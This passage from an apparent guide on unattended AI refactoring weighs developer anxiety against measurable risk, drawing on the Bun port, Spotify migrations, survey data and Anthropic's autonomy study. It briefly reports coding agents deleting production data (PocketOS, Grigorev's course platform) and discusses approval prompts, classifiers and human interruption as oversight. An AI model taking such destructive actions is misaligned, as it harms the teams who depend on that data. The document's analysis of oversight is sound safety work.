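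The Bun port shows that a second copy of the same model can still find real faults. In one case the new code handed memory to another program to close later, then released it immediately. The code compiled, but the reviewing Claude noticed that the other program would use the memory after it had been released. This reviewer had not seen the first Claude's reasoning, much as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode doesn't see the agent's explanations. Throughout the translation, reviewers could also compare the new code with the Zig original.

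The `debug_assert!` regression, by contrast, looks like a shared error. A model that overlooks the difference between the two languages when writing code may well overlook it when reviewing. Sumner doesn't report how many faults the reviewers caught in total, so readers can't calculate the share they missed.

Telling a reviewer to assume the worst can also produce false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models and found that detailed prompts could make them report errors in correct code. If an agent then "repairs" that code, the review has introduced a fault.

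Checks of different kinds can also miss the same fault. In the billing example, the tests don't include a lost reply, the judge is given only the instruction to remove duplication, and the release measurements count errors but not double charges. If each check missed 10% of faults independently, only one fault in a thousand would get past all three. But the merged helper passes them all because nobody had written down the requirement they each depend on, that a charge must never repeat after a lost reply.

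A check that uses a new source of information therefore helps more than another model that reads the same diff. That source could be the old code's behaviour, the provider's records of charges, or a colleague from the payments group.

A team can also use mutation testing to measure how often the tests and the reviewing model miss the same faults, by asking the model to find the planted faults too. If each misses 20 out of 100 faults, and their misses are independent, about four faults should escape both. If 15 escape both, the model catches only a quarter of what the tests miss, and the team should not count it as a full second safeguard. This method covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

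### What the successes have in common

Spotify's migrations and the Bun port differ greatly in size, but they met much the same conditions.

| Condition | Spotify | Bun |
|---|---|---|
| A precise goal | One change at a time, with the desired result described in the prompt, ideally as tests | The same behaviour and architecture in another language |
| Strong tests | Verifiers that run before a pull request opens, with testing by hand where tests were missing | Almost 1.4 million checks that run on both versions |
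| A confined environment | A container with few commands and no permission to push | A separate branch with no users, though agents could disturb each other's work |
| A way back | Ordinary pull requests that a team can refuse or revert | The Zig version remained the stable release for three months after the merge |

Spotify gives "Make this code better" as an example of a bad prompt, because the agent cannot verify that it has succeeded. The overnight instruction to clean up a service has the same problem.

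Both cases also involved people who knew the code. Gergely says that repeating what Bun did requires a motivated engineer who knows the codebase thoroughly, a very strong test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens. Spotify's engineers wrote the tables of matching fields and the verifiers. With automatic checks, these people worked before and after the run instead of during it. They decided beforehand what the agents had to preserve, and afterwards investigated what had gone wrong.

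Both accounts come from companies with something to sell, since Spotify offers its system to other companies and Anthropic sells the model that ported Bun. Companies whose unattended refactorings went badly have less reason to write about them, so these cases show that the approach can work under good conditions, but not how often it works.

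## Anxiety about write access: the reasons and how far they hold

Even with good tests, a sandbox and a way to undo the agent's changes, many developers feel uneasy about letting it edit their code overnight. They can't judge from Spotify's migrations and the Bun port whether their unease is justified, partly because "uneasy" can mean several things.

### Anxiety, risk and distrust

Anxiety is a feeling. Risk is how likely some harm is and how bad it would be, whatever anyone feels about it. Distrust is a judgement that the agent will probably get something wrong.

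Anxiety, risk and a low opinion of the agent can each occur without the others. A developer may feel anxious about an agent on a throwaway machine with no keys, where it can do almost no damage. Grigorev thought the command that deleted his course platform made sense, so he had little reason to feel anxious when the risk was great. A team may also have a low opinion of an agent and still be happy to let it work on a copy of the code.

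Anxiety can be a poor guide to size. Suppose that each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting a database, which would cost the company $500,000, and a 2% chance of producing a faulty refactoring that costs $2,500 to put right. The expected cost per run is the same:

0.0001 × $500,000 = $50

0.02 × $2,500 = $50

Most people would worry far more about losing the database. That is reasonable, because a small company can recover from a dozen bad refactorings in a month of 600 runs but may not survive losing its database once, and the chance of losing it in that month is about 6%. But someone who thinks only about the database may not check for bad refactorings.

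### What developers trust, and what they keep back

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large annual survey. Stack Overflow (2025) asked 33,244 people how much they trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output in their development work. About 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it. Stack Overflow (2026) asked how much people trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their workflow, and this time most of the answers included a condition. The 14,304 responses were:

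| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up every answer that involves some trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% in 2025. The two surveys asked different questions, so somebody who trusts an agent only when they can check its output might well have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025. Trust may have grown, but the two results can't be used to measure by how much.

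The most popular answer, that developers trust changes they can easily verify, doesn't fit refactoring well. A rename is easy to verify. The merged retry helper only looks easy to verify because the tests pass, so a developer would have trusted it on the same grounds.

Developers are more cautious about using AI on production systems than on code. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew and 61% to debug, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. The 2025 survey reported that 76% did not plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring, but this counts only the 25,349 people who had ruled out at least one task. About 33,000 people answered the neighbouring questions, and if as many saw this one, the share of all respondents to it was nearer 58%.

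Refactoring has moved the other way. In an older survey by Sergeyuk and colleagues, 21.9% avoided AI for refactoring, but that was before today's agents. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, has since asked which tasks developers would be ready to leave to AI. The results come from ITmedia's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変* (2026):

| Task | April–June 2025 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
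| Writing tests | 55% | 75% |
| Refactoring | 38% | 60% |
| Writing application logic | 18% | 50% |
| The whole of code review | 33% | 43% |

More developers would let AI refactor code than would let it review code. This is consistent with wanting a person to read the result, but developers who would hand a task to AI could have in mind anything from accepting edits in an open file to scheduling a run at night.

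Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) covers access more directly. In a smaller survey of 1,100 people in April 2026, 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The share who strongly agreed that they were concerned about accuracy fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, and the share for security fell from 56% to 44%. Some of this fall may be due to the change in respondents. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow's annual survey doesn't use a random sample, and that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see it.

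### Harm that nobody can undo or stop in time

The fear of permanent harm has the most dramatic evidence. PocketOS lost its production volume in nine seconds, too fast for anyone watching to read the command and react.

How common are such actions? Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 single actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If these were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would still have a 55% chance of including at least one:

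1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

They almost certainly aren't spread evenly, because customer service agents send emails all day, while refactoring agents mostly edit files and run tests. The figure for refactoring is probably far lower. However, Claude classified the actions one at a time, and it could easily have judged a deletion harmless because it seemed to affect only a test copy.

An agent's speed adds less danger than it seems to, because edits on a branch can wait for a person to review them. Speed matters more for actions that take effect immediately, because a developer can't rely on watching the agent to stop them. The median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds, so a developer who looks away to answer a message may miss the whole turn.

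This worry is therefore a good reason to take a credential away and a poor reason to sit and watch.

### Faults that come to light months later

The repaired helper did no harm until months after the merge, when a colleague raised the number of attempts for lookups. By then the developer who ordered the refactoring had long stopped worrying about it. People tend to be most nervous during the run and in the first days after the release, when a design fault is least likely to show.

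But people leave delayed faults behind as well, and the studies of reverts and later bugs found no sign that agents leave more of them. Such studies can miss a bad design, but there is little evidence that delayed faults are a particular problem with agents.

The number of changes is a better reason for concern. If an agent makes ten times as many refactorings as a person would, with the same share of hidden faults, the team gets ten times as many hidden faults, and a monthly cleanup can keep adding more for years.

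### Responsibility for code that nobody has read

Jules can record its commits in the developer's name alone. If the merged helper charges customers twice, the repository's history may show the name of someone who never opened the file. *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (IT之家, 2026) reports that in JetBrains's 2026 survey of 28,945 developers, 46% felt less ownership of their code after adopting AI. A developer who feels less ownership is still responsible for the helper.

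People often answer for code they haven't read. Hardly any team has read the libraries its service depends on, and a department head answers for the work of dozens of programmers. So the objection to giving agents write access can't be only that nobody has read the code.

A popular library, though, has thousands of other users, who may run into its faults first, and maintainers who can explain it. The merged helper has one user. A colleague who had written the helper could explain it and would remember the mistake the next time they saw two similar functions, but the agent can do neither because its run is over.

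It is reasonable to expect whoever takes responsibility for a refactoring to know what had to stay the same and how the team checked it. Expecting them to have read every line would be too much, because reading a 2,600-line change takes most of a working day. In the billing example, the developer could say only that they had asked for the duplication to be removed and that the tests had passed, which is a poor answer to a customer who has paid twice. A developer who imagines having to give that answer has a good reason to ask the payments group, before the run, what the two helpers are for.

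### Losing track of one's own system

A refactoring can leave a service working exactly as before and still make it harder for the team to work on. Suppose payments start failing at three in the morning. The developer on call remembers which file held the charge helper, opens it and finds that the helper is gone. The new structure may be better, but the developer has to learn it while payments are failing.

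Relatively few developers report this kind of problem. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 31,476 people answered a question about their frustrations with AI tools, and 66% cited solutions that were almost right. Only 16.3% cited difficulty understanding how or why the code worked, and 20% said they had become less confident in their own problem-solving. Of the 12,823 people who answered about the effects of agents, 63% agreed that agents had helped them learn about new technologies or codebases faster.

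These are opinions, and people are bad at judging whether they still understand a system. Someone who has lost track of one may not notice until they need to repair it. The 2025 question also covered AI tools in general, and a developer who accepts suggestions one at a time sees much more of the code than one who receives a finished refactoring.

The worry can also assume an understanding that the team never had. Before the refactoring, the billing developer didn't know why charges and lookups had different retry rules, and nobody on that side of the company knew about the condition that the agent removed from the code. A team can check its understanding before a refactoring by asking one person to explain, without an agent's help, what happens to a charge when the connection breaks. If that person can't, an agent that documents the old code first would leave the team understanding more than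 it did.

### Worry about skill and work

Some of the anxiety is about being replaced. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey were concerned that AI might replace them. In JetBrains's surveys, nearly a quarter of respondents believed that AI would eventually take over coding and replace human developers completely, up from 8% in 2024. Among frequent users of coding agents, the share was 37%. Frequent use doesn't seem to reduce this fear. Perhaps frequent users have seen more of what agents can do, or perhaps people who already expected to be replaced started using agents sooner.

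Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) relays interviews with two programmers whose experiences with agents differ sharply. Marc Backes, a senior software engineer, called his work with agents "definitely less fulfilling". Willison said that the tools had made his job "a lot more fulfilling" because he could finish projects alone that used to need a small team. He is also his own manager, which probably contributes to his satisfaction.

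One reason for the anxiety is that developers may lose skill. The software company Adaptavist surveyed 1,000 developers in five countries. According to ITPro's *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’*, 63% said that AI had reduced how much they learned through hands-on coding, and seven in ten worried that junior developers were becoming too reliant on it. Nobody tested the respondents' skills, so the survey is better evidence that developers worry about losing skill than that they are losing it. But programmers who rarely separate two tangled functions will plausibly get worse at noticing when an agent has done it badly, and a team that relies on human review needs some people who can notice.

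Fear of losing their jobs can lead developers to give an agent too little write access or too much, even though that fear is not evidence of whether a particular run is safe. One developer may refuse to let an agent fix variable names because the work used to be theirs. Another may grant far too much access for the reason Backes gives for using AI at all: "If I don't keep up, I will be left behind."

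### More automatic approval and more interruptions

If anxiety about write access came mostly from unfamiliarity, it should fade with use. Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, has the most data on this. In interactive Claude Code sessions, people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

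Anthropic reads this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, so stepping in looks like a learned skill.

Habit could explain part of this pattern. By default, Claude Code then required approval for each action, so anyone who wanted fewer prompts had to change the settings, and more people will have done so by their hundredth session than by their tenth. Once the prompts are gone, interrupting is the main way left to reject an action, so some interruptions may replace refusals even though people supervise the agent no more closely than before. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human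 input.

The curves may also reflect selection. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared 152 days later, so a user needed about five sessions every day to reach 750. Such people are hardly typical, and those who lost work to an agent in their first week may have quit long before. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 38% of daily users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 47% of weekly users, but here too it is unclear whether using AI builds trust or people who already trust it use it more.

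All three probably play a part. To separate them, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session and include those who left. The change of default in August 2026 offers another test, because new users now start in auto mode. If their interruptions also begin at about 5% and rise with experience, interruptions taking the place of refusals can't be the whole explanation. A sample of sessions with planted faults would show whether people stop the right turns, which a count of interruptions doesn't.

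Anthropic's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This doesn't contradict the other finding, because the figures count interventions per session rather than per turn and track change over calendar time rather than with a user's experience. They suggest that people intervene less when the agent needs less help.

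The study has a more basic limit when applied to background work, where there may be nobody present to interrupt the agent. The experienced users who granted more freedom were still at the keyboard often enough to stop the agent in one turn out of eleven. Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops) and sometimes to clarify a vague request (13%). An agent that has such a question at night must either wait until morning for an answer or guess.

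### How much a clean record proves

Good results can also reassure people. If the billing team has run its agent 200 times without a fault, it is natural to relax, but how far does that record justify it?

If each run has the same chance p of producing a fault, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so good a record would occur only 5% of the time:

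(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an agent has made 200 runs without a faulty change, the 95% upper bound on its rate of faulty changes is about 3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%. A team that runs the agent 20 times a night makes about 600 runs a month, so this clean record is still compatible with about nine faulty changes a month.

| Clean runs so far | Upper bound on the fault rate | Faulty changes in 600 runs at that rate |
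|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 90 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | fewer than 1 |

The upper bound is a pessimistic estimate, and the real rate could be zero. Someone who initially considered every fault rate equally likely would now estimate it at 1 ÷ 202, or about 0.5%, which means three faulty changes a month. A single fault in the 200 runs would raise the upper bound only to about 2.4%, so a team that loses all confidence after one fault was either overconfident before or is overreacting now.

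This assumes the runs are alike. If 190 of them removed unused imports, they are very weak evidence of what the agent will do with two retry helpers. The record is also less informative when the model or repository changes. Teams tend to assign harder jobs as they gain confidence, so the old runs become less relevant just when people rely on them most.

It also assumes that a run with no known fault has no fault. If the team notices only one fault in ten within the period it is counting, the true rate after 200 runs without a known fault could still be as high as 15%, or 90 faulty changes a month. The merged helper, for example, would have counted as a clean run the morning after.

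A clean record is very weak evidence that an agent won't cause a rare disaster. To show with the same confidence that an agent deletes a database in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, the team would need 30,000 runs without a deletion, which would take more than four years at 600 runs a month. Checking that the agent's credentials can't delete the database takes an afternoon and provides much better evidence.

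### When the worry helps

Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told TechRadar that developers' scepticism now acts as "a critical safeguard". His company sells verified technical knowledge to businesses that use AI, so he has a commercial interest in that scepticism. He is right if it changes what people do, but Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that it often doesn't, at least at approval prompts.

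Anxiety is useful when it points to something a person can check. A developer who thinks "I don't like this" can make that feeling useful by asking what would have to happen for the fear to come true. Anxiety deserves the most attention when it comes from someone with knowledge that the agent and the tests lack. If a colleague from the payments group feels uneasy about a shared helper but can't immediately say why, it is worth holding the merge for an hour while they work it out.

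Otherwise people tend to fall back on rituals, which take time and would turn out the same whatever the agent had done.

| Worry | A check that could catch the problem | A ritual |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could delete our data | Try to delete a test volume with the agent's own credential | Watch the activity feed scroll past |
| Customers could pay twice | Run a charge whose reply gets lost | Run the existing tests again |
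| We won't understand the new code | Have a colleague explain a failed charge from it | Skim the diff |
| I will have to answer for this | Write down what had to stay the same, and who checked it | Get a second approval from someone who hasn't read it |
| The agent may have misunderstood me | Compare its plan with what the payments group says | Ask it whether it is sure |

A review ritual becomes a real check if some likely answer would stop the merge. Skimming the diff is worth doing if the reader is looking for deleted conditions, and asking the agent whether it is sure sometimes leads it to find a real mistake.

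Rituals also do some harm, because they reduce anxiety without reducing the risk. A developer who has run the same tests for a third time feels calmer and goes home. If they had stayed uneasy, they might have asked someone in payments why there were two helpers.
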